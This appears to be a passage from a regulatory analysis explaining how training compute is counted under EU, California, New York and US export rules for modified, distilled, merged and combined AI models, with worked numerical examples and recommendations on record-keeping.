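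Even under the stricter reading, a model can pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to report it. Once the second company is a provider, its model becomes the new original. The third company adds 30% of that model's training compute and is not a provider, while the fourth adds 39% and is. The pattern repeats, so the eighth company becomes the provider of a model with 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The ninth adds 30%, which takes the total past 10^25, but has nothing to report. A notice would be required only if a tenth company continued the training.

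Adding up all modifications since the last provider would not make the ninth company responsible either, since it is the first to modify the eighth company's model. To close the gap, a rule would have to make anyone who takes a model past 10^25 FLOP responsible for it, whatever share of the compute they added.

Nine-company chains are unlikely because the last company would need almost as much compute as Moonshot used to pretrain K2, and companies with such resources seldom build on a model that has already passed through several others. Shorter chains are more plausible and can also cross the threshold. If each company adds just under a third to the running total, two can take an original of 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP past the threshold, and three can do so from 4.3 × 10^24.

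One company could also modify the same model twice, adding 20% in March and another 20% in October. The guidelines don't specify whether this counts as one modification or two. The company should add them together because the version it offers in October contains both, which puts the total at 40%, over the limit. Otherwise, a company could stay under the limit by splitting a large modification into smaller ones.

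### How US rules have treated someone else's base model

California's SB 53 has no one-third criterion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's compute count as cumulative across initial training and later fine-tuning or modification. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it for a further 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the resulting model is a frontier model.

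The second company's status as a frontier developer is less certain. The statute's definition depends on the computing power that the person training the model has used or intends to use. On a narrow reading, the company has used only 2 × 10^25 operations, so it is not covered and the frontier model has no frontier developer. A broad reading also counts the original run, even if someone else carried it out, because the definition of a frontier model includes it. But then a university that fine-tuned an open model of 2 × 10^26 operations on a few chips would also become a frontier developer. The legislature probably did not intend that, so the narrow reading seems better, though relying on it without advice would be risky for a company that adds a large amount of compute.

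California had earlier tried to set a fixed limit in SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill treated fine-tuning, which a California Assembly committee analysis describes as adjusting the weights of a trained model, as a separate way to become responsible for a model. Under the final version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below either figure, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's duty to guard against serious harm would have extended to it. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible after a small modification,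 even though it might have had no control over what the modifier did.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export controls on the weights of advanced closed models. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, operations used in later training such as fine-tuning counted toward the threshold of 10^26, but those used to collect and curate the training data did not. Published open weights were exempt. A company that built on them privately came under the rule only if its additional training exceeded the higher of two figures, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives as 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The second figure is higher once that model's training has used more than 10^26 operations, so the limit then rises with the compute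 used to train it. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

These limits can differ widely. For example, an outsider might privately add 3.2 × 10^25 operations to the most advanced open model, which has used 1.2 × 10^26. This is a 27% increase and costs well over $10 million.

| Rule | Limit in this case | Is the outsider responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU one-third criterion | 4.0 × 10^25 | No, unless the Commission finds a significant change |
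| California SB 53 | No separate limit for modifiers | Not on the narrow reading |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3.0 × 10^25 and $10 million | Yes |
| 2025 export rule (rescinded) | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes, if it exports the weights |

The two rules that would have covered the outsider never took full effect. As training runs grow, a fixed limit like SB 1047's becomes easier to exceed, while a relative limit like the EU's lets developers who modify the largest models use more and more compute before they become providers.

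### Measuring the change in behaviour

All these limits use compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change directly. The study is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as Erben and colleagues' report, and neither represents the Commission's position. The same behavioural test would apply whoever made the change, so a provider's own new version could count as a new model, which the guidelines rule out.

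Their preferred method tests both models on tasks of varying difficulty and gives each a level in four broad cognitive domains. It then adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. With invented levels for two successive modifications:

| Version | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
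| After the first modifier | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| After the second modifier | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The second modifier moved the model by 0.7, and the two steps add up to 1.2. If the limit were 1.0, neither modifier's change would exceed it alone, but the final model would differ from the original by more than the limit. A regulator could discover this by testing the first and last models, without compute records from the companies in between. The regulator would still have to decide that the first model was the right baseline.

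The steps add up in this way only if successive changes never move the same capability in opposite directions. If the second modifier reversed the first one's changes, the distance would shrink. This makes sense for a measure of change, but compute keeps rising even when a model ends up where it began.

The study also considers comparing the models' answers question by question. It uses a score that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

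similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.8 and expected agreement of 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. Models that give identical, fully confident answers score 1, and independent models score about 0. The two methods can disagree, because two models with the same overall capability may fail on different questions, and a modified model may answer every easy question as before but manage much harder ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability levels for general-purpose models because the question-by-question results depend heavily on which tests the regulator picks.

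The study sets no limit for either method and leaves that decision to policymakers. Capability levels also don't capture changes in a model's tendencies, which matter for systemic risk. For example, fine-tuning might make a model comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse while barely changing its capabilities. The study suggests adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leaves the details to later work.

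It also explains what evidence would justify a compute limit such as one third. Researchers would apply one modification method to several models, vary the amount of compute or data, and measure how much the models' capabilities changed. They would set a limit only if the amount of compute or data predicted the change. The results would probably differ by method, because some fine-tuning techniques achieve more with less compute and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer digits, can alter a model's behaviour with no training compute.

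In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a legal test that combines compute with other factors. They also recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would let a company in the middle of a chain of modifications find out how much training its model had already received.

It is hard to avoid relying partly on compute, because a company can compare behaviour only after it has trained the modified model. An outside company planning to add 31% of the original training compute can apply the one-third criterion before it reserves any chips, and a regulator can receive notice before training starts. Behavioural tests are more useful after training, when the added compute is below a third but the Commission suspects that the model has changed significantly.

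## Count distillation and synthetic data

A company can also build on an existing model without reusing any of its parameters. In distillation, it trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If the student starts from random parameters, tracing its checkpoints backwards never leads to the teacher, even though much of the student's ability may come from the teacher's training. The EU, California and New York all leave the computation used to train the teacher out of the student's total. They differ in how they treat the computation the teacher uses to generate the training data, which can be several times the amount used to train the student.

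### How a student learns from a teacher

The teacher can supply text or probabilities. To supply text, the teacher answers a set of prompts, and the company trains the student to predict the answers token by token, as it would with human-written text. These answers are synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates.

Probabilities carry more information. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "purple" almost nothing. A student that learns from text sees only "Canberra", while one that learns from the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake and purple is not. Training reduces the same error in both cases:

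error = −Σ (target probability of a token × logarithm of the student's probability for it)

The loss is a sum over the whole vocabulary. When the student trains on text, the target is 1 for the token that appears and 0 for all others. The teacher's probabilities replace these targets when the student trains on them directly. The student's own training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token either way, so its compute doesn't measure the quality of the targets.

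A student can gain a lot from a small training run because the teacher has already done the compute-heavy work of finding good answers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for why distillation works, including the information in the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers and less noise in the training targets, and notes that none is generally accepted.

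In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. These probabilities are used to correct the student's own mistakes, so the training data depends on the student's current state.

### What students gained in recent experiments

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. A better teacher usually produced a better student, and some students outperformed their teachers. Beyond some point, however, a better teacher produced a worse student because the student could no longer imitate it.

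They also compared distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. When they included the teacher's training in the budget, distillation never produced a better student than training directly on ordinary text. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. A company therefore saves no real compute by training a teacher for a single student. It can still lower the student's reported total, because the law does not count the teacher's training.

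In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity each stage used on a single H100 chip. They fine-tuned three smaller, already pretrained models on instructions, mathematics and code, using either the original answers or answers from a teacher model with 32 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five tests, as a fraction of the teacher's result.

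| Student's parameters | Score with original answers | Score with teacher's text | Score with teacher's probabilities | Energy for teacher to write text (kWh) | Energy to train student on that text (kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 10.60 | 5.35 |
| 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 10.60 | 16.60 |
| 13 billion | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.60 | 28.65 |

Training on the teacher's answers barely helped the smallest student and made the larger two worse overall, but the effect varied by subject. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 74 to 77 on school mathematics problems and fell from 69 to 55 on a test of general knowledge. Since training on a teacher's answers can improve one skill and weaken others, the teacher's total compute is a poor guide to what the student can do.

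For the smallest student, generating the text took about twice as much energy as training on it. The ratio in FLOP would probably be lower, since chips do fewer operations per unit of energy when generating text. Published compute figures often omit this stage. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), for instance, reports 16 to 37 chip-hours for training its students and excludes the separate stages that prepared the teachers.

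### Three costs and a worked example

Erben and colleagues divide the compute for training on synthetic data into three parts: training the teacher, running it to generate the data, and training the student. The usual estimates for the last two are about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens, and the company trains a student model with 10^10 parameters on them.

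| Cost | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Generating the text | 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | Given | 5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 90, and only the last exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold. Generation takes almost seven times as much compute as the student's training, because the teacher is 20 times larger and generating a token takes a third as much compute per parameter as training on it.

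A teacher that supplies probabilities for existing text also has to process all 10 trillion tokens, which takes the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher that rewrites web pages has to read each page as well as write the new version. If the inputs are as long as the outputs, generation compute doubles to 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the middle total becomes 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Reusing the text has the opposite effect. If the teacher wrote only 2.5 trillion tokens and the student trained on them four times, the student's training would still take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but generation would fall to 10^24. Developers with plenty of compute may prefer not to repeat text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which distils models of 300 million parameters, recommends generating more teacher data instead. Under a rule that counts generation, the extra data could push a training run that is near a threshold over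 it.

### What the Commission counts

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the student counts, but the compute used to train the teacher, which the annex calls a parent model, does not. Compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, counts if the data is not publicly accessible.

In the example, the student's cumulative total is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the text is private, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Counting discarded text would put the total above the threshold if the teacher generated more than 23.5 trillion tokens to produce the 10 trillion the company kept. The student, with only 10 billion parameters, would then fall under the presumption of systemic risk, mostly because of the teacher's computation.

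The narrower total, for deciding whether the student is a general-purpose model at all, is 6 × 10^23, which already exceeds the 10^23 threshold.

Some law-firm summaries misstate the treatment of synthetic data, so a provider should work from the annex itself. The annex excludes the compute used to train a parent model, whether the data is public or private. It also excludes the compute used to generate data, but only if the data is publicly accessible. Neither exclusion covers the compute used to run a teacher to produce private data. The annex doesn't specifically mention a teacher's probabilities, but the compute that produces them contributes to the student's capabilities, so the general rule appears to cover it.

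The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This reasoning makes sense for a provider that collects web pages, some of which a model wrote, but less sense for one that publishes its own synthetic data. If the company in the example released its 10 trillion tokens, the total would fall from 4.6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^23 on a literal reading, although the company had done the same work and knew exactly which text its model had written. The guidelines don't say when the data must become public or whether the provider must also publish the discarded samples. Providers may be reluctant to give their data to competitors, but one whose status depended on doing so should expect the Commission to object.

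The exclusion for parent models also depends on how the student is initialized. Suppose the company cuts the teacher down to 10^10 parameters and trains the student from what remains. The student then contains some of the teacher's parameters, so the Commission's rule on reused parameters applies and the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP counts. Two students of the same size, trained on the same text, could therefore have totals that differ by a factor of 12.

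### What the expert report counts

Erben and colleagues treat synthetic text like any other reusable dataset, so they don't count the computation used to train the teacher or generate the text. But they do count the computation a frozen teacher uses to supply probabilities, because they regard the probabilities as specific to the student. In the example, their total is 6 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher supplies text and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it supplies probabilities.

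They acknowledge that excluding synthetic data generation is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which lists it. A provider can't safely rely on this exclusion, since both the recital and the Commission's guidelines suggest that generating private synthetic data counts.

Their distinction between text and probabilities is also less clear than it looks. Lambert and Luccioni saved the teacher's probabilities for its 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position, and noted that a developer could reuse them for several students. These probabilities don't depend on any student's state, so they fail the experts' two-question test, even though the experts list this kind of distillation among the techniques to count. On-policy distillation fits the test much better, because the student's current state determines which text the teacher assesses.

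That assessment can take little compute. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distils a Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, into students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The teacher's forward pass takes about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, a quarter of the compute needed to update the larger student.

The experts treat other auxiliary models the same way. They exclude ordinary data preparation, which would cover a small model that filters web pages once before training. They count a process that keeps choosing new data based on the student's current weaknesses. If two models train against each other, so that each one's progress depends on the other's, they count both the training and the running of the second model. The Commission is more lenient because it excludes the training of auxiliary models, with no exception for models that develop together.

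| Rule and type of data | Teacher's training | Generation | Total in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, private data | Excluded | Counted | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Commission, publicly accessible data | Excluded | Excluded | 6 × 10^23 |
| Expert report, reusable text | Excluded | Excluded | 6 × 10^23 |
| Expert report, teacher's probabilities | Excluded | Counted | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| California, and New York as amended | Not listed | Not listed | 6 × 10^23, or 4.6 × 10^24 on a broad reading |

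### New York's clause for distilled models

New York's legislature originally took another approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classified a student as a frontier model if a developer produced it by distilling a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute for it. The teacher itself had to meet the bill's compute and cost tests. This approach avoided adding the teacher's operations to the student's, and the $5 million condition excluded students that were cheap to produce.

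That condition was narrower than it looked, because the bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run, at average cloud prices. On the natural reading, this excludes the cost of generating the synthetic data. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and achieves 40% utilisation, training the student in the example would cost about $1.1 million, and generating its data would bring the total to about $8 million. So even if the teacher had been large enough to qualify, the clause would not have covered the student unless the cost included generating its data.

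The bill's definition of distillation left further gaps. It required a supervised learning technique in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, asks how often a distillation would both cost more than $5 million and match the original model. The bill also didn't explain how to compare the two models' capabilities if, for example, the smaller one equaled the larger at programming but was far behind at everything else.

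Teachers can also be smaller or weaker than their students. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that transfers to the student the change reinforcement learning made in a small teacher, instead of copying the teacher's final behaviour. Two of the students already outperformed the teacher before the method improved them. Such a method would fall outside the clause whenever the student was the larger model.

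The distillation clause is no longer in the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 amendment, repeals the original article and replaces it with a definition that does not mention distillation. Cooley also reports that the amendment removed the clause and the cost threshold. A National Law Review summary wrongly describes both as still part of the amended law.

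From 1 January 2027, a distilled model will therefore be a frontier model in New York only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations. As in California, it is unsettled whether that total includes the operations used to generate training data, but this doesn't matter for a student as small as the one in the example.

### Whether the teacher's training should count

The strongest reason to count the teacher's compute is that compute thresholds are meant to identify capable models. A student that performs nearly as well as a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP may deserve similar scrutiny, but its own total of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP would not trigger it. A company could also keep a large teacher in-house and sell only its students. If the teacher was used only for research and development, it might fall outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission could respond that producing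 training data was essential to the company's products, so the teacher falls within its broad view of placing a model on the market. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

Opponents of including the teacher usually object to double counting. If one teacher trains ten students, its 5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear in ten totals, although the company used that compute only once. This would be an error in a company-wide total, but it is less of a problem when counting by model, since no one objects when two products built from one checkpoint both include that checkpoint's training.

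Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid the repetition, but a company could then bring nine models below the EU threshold by training a tenth. With nine students like the one in the example, each would have a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. With ten, each would receive 5 × 10^24 FLOP from the teacher and have a total of 9.6 × 10^24, just below it.

Overcounting is a more serious objection. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter model trained partly on a few million documents written by four outside models, two from OpenAI and two from Mistral. If training any of those teachers had taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a rule that counted teachers' full training compute would put this very small model in the same class as the most advanced ones. The teachers may also have been trained on the output of earlier models, so the rule would need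 to specify how far back to count.

Counting only part of the teacher's training would require a way to measure its contribution. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody has one, because even if tests showed how much a teacher had improved a student, there would be no reliable way to convert that improvement into FLOP. Results from Busbridge and colleagues support this, since two teachers that predict text equally well can produce equally good students even if one took far more compute to train.

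Leaving out the teacher's training is therefore the better rule for a threshold, though the threshold will then miss some capable student models. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities. It would find these models more easily if providers named the teacher when describing their training data.

### When the teacher belongs to another company

The Commission's rule has no exception for private data from someone else's model. If a company pays to use a closed model through an API and trains on the answers, it should count the forward passes that produced them. But it doesn't control the chips and usually doesn't know how many active parameters the model has, so it can't make either of the usual estimates. The problem grows with the number of teacher models. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that drew on 17 models, many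 of them closed.

The company knows how many tokens it received, so it can calculate a range for the compute used to generate them. Suppose it bought a trillion tokens and thinks the teacher has between 5 × 10^10 and 5 × 10^11 active parameters. Generation then took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. If the rest of the student's total is 8 × 10^24, the student is below the EU threshold at either end of the range. If the rest is 9.5 × 10^24, the total is between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, and the company should ask the seller for a better figure or notify.

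The price of synthetic data also limits how much compute could have gone into generating it. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding models, puts the cost of one training example from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a closed Anthropic model, at about $0.52. At $2.50 an hour, that would rent an H100 for 12 and a half minutes, enough for at most 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP. A hundred thousand examples would then account for no more than 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same calculation, a company would have to spend about $7 million before its purchases alone could reach 10^25 FLOP.

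This limit holds only if the seller covers the cost of its chips, and it rises when newer chips perform more operations per dollar. It is far too loose to meet the Commission's 30% margin. It can still show that a small purchase can't matter. The company should record the price, the number of tokens and its assumptions either way.

Erben and colleagues warn against treating companies differently according to whether they generate synthetic data themselves or buy it. The Commission's rule is formally the same for both, but a company that runs its own teacher model can calculate almost exactly how much compute the data took to generate, while a customer has to guess. If the seller won't disclose the size of its model, the customer can't improve that guess.

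## Count merged and combined models

A developer can also build a model by combining the parameters of models that it or others have trained. Combining them takes minutes and almost no computation, so the total depends on how much of the earlier training counts. In the main example below, the total is 8.5 × 10^24, 1.15 × 10^25 or 2.55 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the rule, and only the lowest figure is under the EU threshold.

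### Four ways to combine models

The simplest operation averages several checkpoints from one training run. Each parameter in the new model is a weighted average of its values in those checkpoints:

merged parameter = w₁ × value in checkpoint 1 + w₂ × value in checkpoint 2 + …

The averaging weights add up to 1, and the merged model has the same size and design as each checkpoint. Averaging helps because individual updates often push the parameters slightly too far, and these errors partly cancel.

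A developer can instead copy a base model, train each copy on a different subject and merge the copies, or branches. It measures how far each branch has moved from the base, then adds a fraction of each movement to the base:

merged parameter = base value + a₁ × (value in branch 1 − base value) + a₂ × (value in branch 2 − base value) + …

If a parameter is 0.20 in the base model, 0.26 in a mathematics branch and 0.18 in a coding branch, adding half of each branch's change to the base value gives 0.20 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.22.

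A developer can also build a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. The developer keeps parts of each model side by side in a larger network and adds a router, a component that chooses which parts process each token. In Branch-Train-Mix, an established method, the router starts from random numbers, so the combined model needs further training. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to avoid that training.

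Routing between separate models changes none of their parameters. Software sends each request to the most suitable model, or sends it to several and picks the best answer. A method's name doesn't always show whether models were merged. In Branch-Train-Merge, as *MixtureKit* (2025) describes it, a developer trains copies of a base model on different data and then combines their predictions, but may also merge the copies into one model. A company should therefore classify its method by what happened to the parameters.

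### How much capability merging adds

Several large developers average checkpoints during pretraining. Meta did so for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek has disclosed merging for V3. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team tested the technique on models with up to 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. Averaging raised the score of a model with 10 billion active parameters from 54.3 to 61.6 on a set of programming problems.

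Developers can get much of this gain without averaging, by lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, towards the end of training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best averages beat individual checkpoints by 2 to 4 points across 12 tests. The gap almost closed over the last 5 trillion tokens, as NVIDIA reduced the learning rate. NVIDIA still chose an average as its final base model.

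NVIDIA also estimates that averaging can save about 16% of pretraining compute, because a developer can judge a half-trained model without a separate run to finish it. This saving probably wouldn't change the reported total, since those separate runs only measure progress and the European Commission excludes purely diagnostic compute.

Merging branches gives less consistent results. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five specialised versions of each of two Qwen3 models, one each for mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and using tools. The scores below are averages over eight tests.

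| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Specialised models, each tested on its own subject | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| One merged model | 63.7 | 53.7 |

One merged model almost matched five separate ones on average, but it lost some of their skills. On a hard test of following instructions, the smaller merged model scored 41.0, against 49.0 for the specialised one. Given 32 attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition, the merged models did no better than the base models. Merging made correct answers more frequent but did not widen the range of problems the models could solve.

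Merging can also fail badly. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics model and a coding model, each with 4 billion parameters. As they gave the coding model more weight, the score on a mathematics test fell from about 85 to below 50. Branches trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two subjects still scored well in both after merging.

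The largest study looked at how the benefit changes with the number of models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The average prediction error followed

error = floor + A ÷ (k + b),

where k is the number of specialised models merged, and the floor, A and b are constants for a given model size. Merging five of nine available models gave 85% of the total improvement, and six gave 90%. If each branch takes the same compute, a total that adds them all keeps rising at the same rate after the improvement has nearly stopped.

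Developers also merge branches to make finished models. Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports training one branch for science and mathematics, one for coding and one for tool use, then merging them and applying a final round of reinforcement learning. The model has 560 billion parameters, 27 billion of them active, and its reinforcement learning took nearly 20% as much compute as pretraining. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built an internal model by merging three branches one after another. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), leading developers often train specialised models and then combine them, but merging often gives worse results than other methods, such as distillation.

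### Adding up merged branches

Suppose a company trains a base model with 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains three branches from the base, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and merges them.

| Rule | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest component | 7.0 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Unique compute, with the shared base counted once | 7.0 × 10^24 + 3 × 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^25 |
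| Sum of every component's total | 3 × 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.55 × 10^25 |

Only the middle figure equals the computation the company performed to make this model. The largest component leaves out two branches whose training shaped the merged parameters, and the full sum counts the base three times, although the company trained it once.

Summing the compute of every component is even less plausible when the components are checkpoints from one training run. Pretraining NVIDIA's model took about 6 × 12 × 10^9 × 25 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, and its final average covered 500 billion tokens, or about 20 checkpoints. Adding up the compute behind each checkpoint would give about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold, even though the whole run used less than a fifth of the threshold.

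The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train any weights they combine, including by merging or averaging. It doesn't specify whether to count a shared base model's compute only once. However, the AI Act refers to computation "used for training", and copying a trained base model doesn't use that compute again. Erben and colleagues recommend counting unique compute for both checkpoints and branches. They add that even this may overstate what merging contributes, and warn that thresholds can discourage useful techniques by penalising them.

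California's statute doesn't mention merging, but it counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, which also suggests a total of 1.15 × 10^25 here.

The fractions used in the merge don't affect the count. Wu and colleagues multiplied every branch's movement by 0.6, but 60% of a branch's movement still required all of its training. A branch drops out of the count only if the developer gives it a fraction of zero, because it then contributes nothing to the parameters.

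### The same skills with different totals

Instead of merging the branches, the company could train one model on all three subjects together, or distil the branches into a fresh copy of the base. At both model sizes Wu and colleagues tested, the three methods' average scores differed by at most 1.4 points. Joint training took about 0.6 times as much compute as training the specialised models separately. Distillation took less than 0.2 times as much, but the specialised models had to be trained first.

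Applied to the example, those ratios give:

| Method | Compute used | Total under the Commission's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge the branches | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| Train on all subjects together | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Distil the branches into a copy of the base | Up to 1.24 × 10^25 | Up to 7.9 × 10^24 |

Distillation uses the most compute but has the lowest reported total, because the Commission excludes the training of teacher models. The ratios come from small models and may differ for large ones. Still, a company whose total is just above the threshold could bring it below by distilling its branches instead of merging them, without making the model noticeably less capable.

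### Assembling ten models into one

Erben and colleagues ask how to count the compute of a mixture-of-experts model that a company builds by combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Adding the compute of all ten gives 10^26 FLOP. The experts recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so it would not cover the combined model.

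The experts' reason is that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its components already had, as a set of separate models would. They concede that a company could hide compute this way, for example by combining one model of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP with nine of 9.5 × 10^24. Training all ten would take 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company would report 9.9 × 10^24. The experts have seen no evidence that companies do this and suggest reconsidering the rule if any start.

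The experts' two rules are hard to reconcile. For merged models, they add the branches together, even though merging fits every branch into the space of one model, so skills can interfere and disappear. For mixture-of-experts models, they count only the largest component, even though these models keep separate pathways, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to preserve specialised abilities.

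They also add the components' compute when a developer joins separately trained text and image models. If the text model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the image model 4 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The total would be only 8 × 10^24 if the developer called the same combination a mixture of experts, and a rule shouldn't depend on that label.

Counting unique compute is the better rule for assembled models too. It fits the European Commission's guidelines, which cover the integration of existing weights and don't limit the count to the largest component. If the ten models have no shared ancestry, their total is 10^26. If they all started from one base of 9 × 10^24 and each added 10^24, the total is 1.9 × 10^25. The compute for training the router and for any later training of the combined model is added to either total.

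These totals stay the same even if the combined model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A reduction for unused parameters applies to training a mixture-of-experts model, but each of these ten models was trained separately before the company combined them.

A sum may still overstate the assembled model's capabilities. In the EU, its provider can use weak benchmark results to contest the presumption of systemic risk, which is a better remedy than leaving nine models out of the count.

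### Routing between separate models

If the company keeps the ten models separate and puts a router in front of them, Erben and colleagues don't combine their totals, so each model stays at 10^25. They argue that if none of the models has high-impact capabilities, the group is unlikely to have them either.

This fits the Commission's wording, because the company hasn't combined any weights. But users may notice little difference between ten models behind a router and one assembled model that counts as 10^26 FLOP. A company could therefore avoid a combined total by keeping its models separate. If regulators counted the models together, though, any service that offered a choice of models could pass the threshold without further training. A regulator worried about such a service would do better to test it as a whole than to broaden the definition of training compute.

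### What to record

The right rule for each operation determines which records the company needs:

| Operation | What to count | Ancestry records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging checkpoints of one run | All training up to the latest checkpoint used | Which checkpoints went into the average and when the run saved them |
| Merging branches | The shared base once, plus each branch | Where each branch began, its compute since then and its fraction in the merge |
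| Assembling a mixture-of-experts model | Each distinct stage of training once, plus the router and later training | The full ancestry of every source model |
| Routing between separate models | A separate total for each model | Which models the service uses, and evidence that they remain separate |

Erben and colleagues propose that providers keep records such as chip allocations and utilisation. These are enough to calculate the compute of each stage, but they don't show which stages two models share. The company should therefore give every stage an identifier, record its starting checkpoint and compute, and list the models that went into each merge. It can then trace the finished model back through all its ancestors and add each stage's compute once.

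Repeated merging makes it essential to count shared compute only once. Kim and colleagues propose training several branches, merging them and using the result as the base for the next round. Suppose the company in the first example trains its branches over three such rounds, with three branches of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in each. The unique total is still 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company added up its component models' full totals at every merge, it would count the original base 27 times and reach 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 18 times the compute it used.

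A company that merges other developers' published models may be unable to trace them this far. If it can't establish that two models share a base, it can add their full totals to get a safe upper limit. If that limit is below the threshold, the company needs no further ancestry records to show that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

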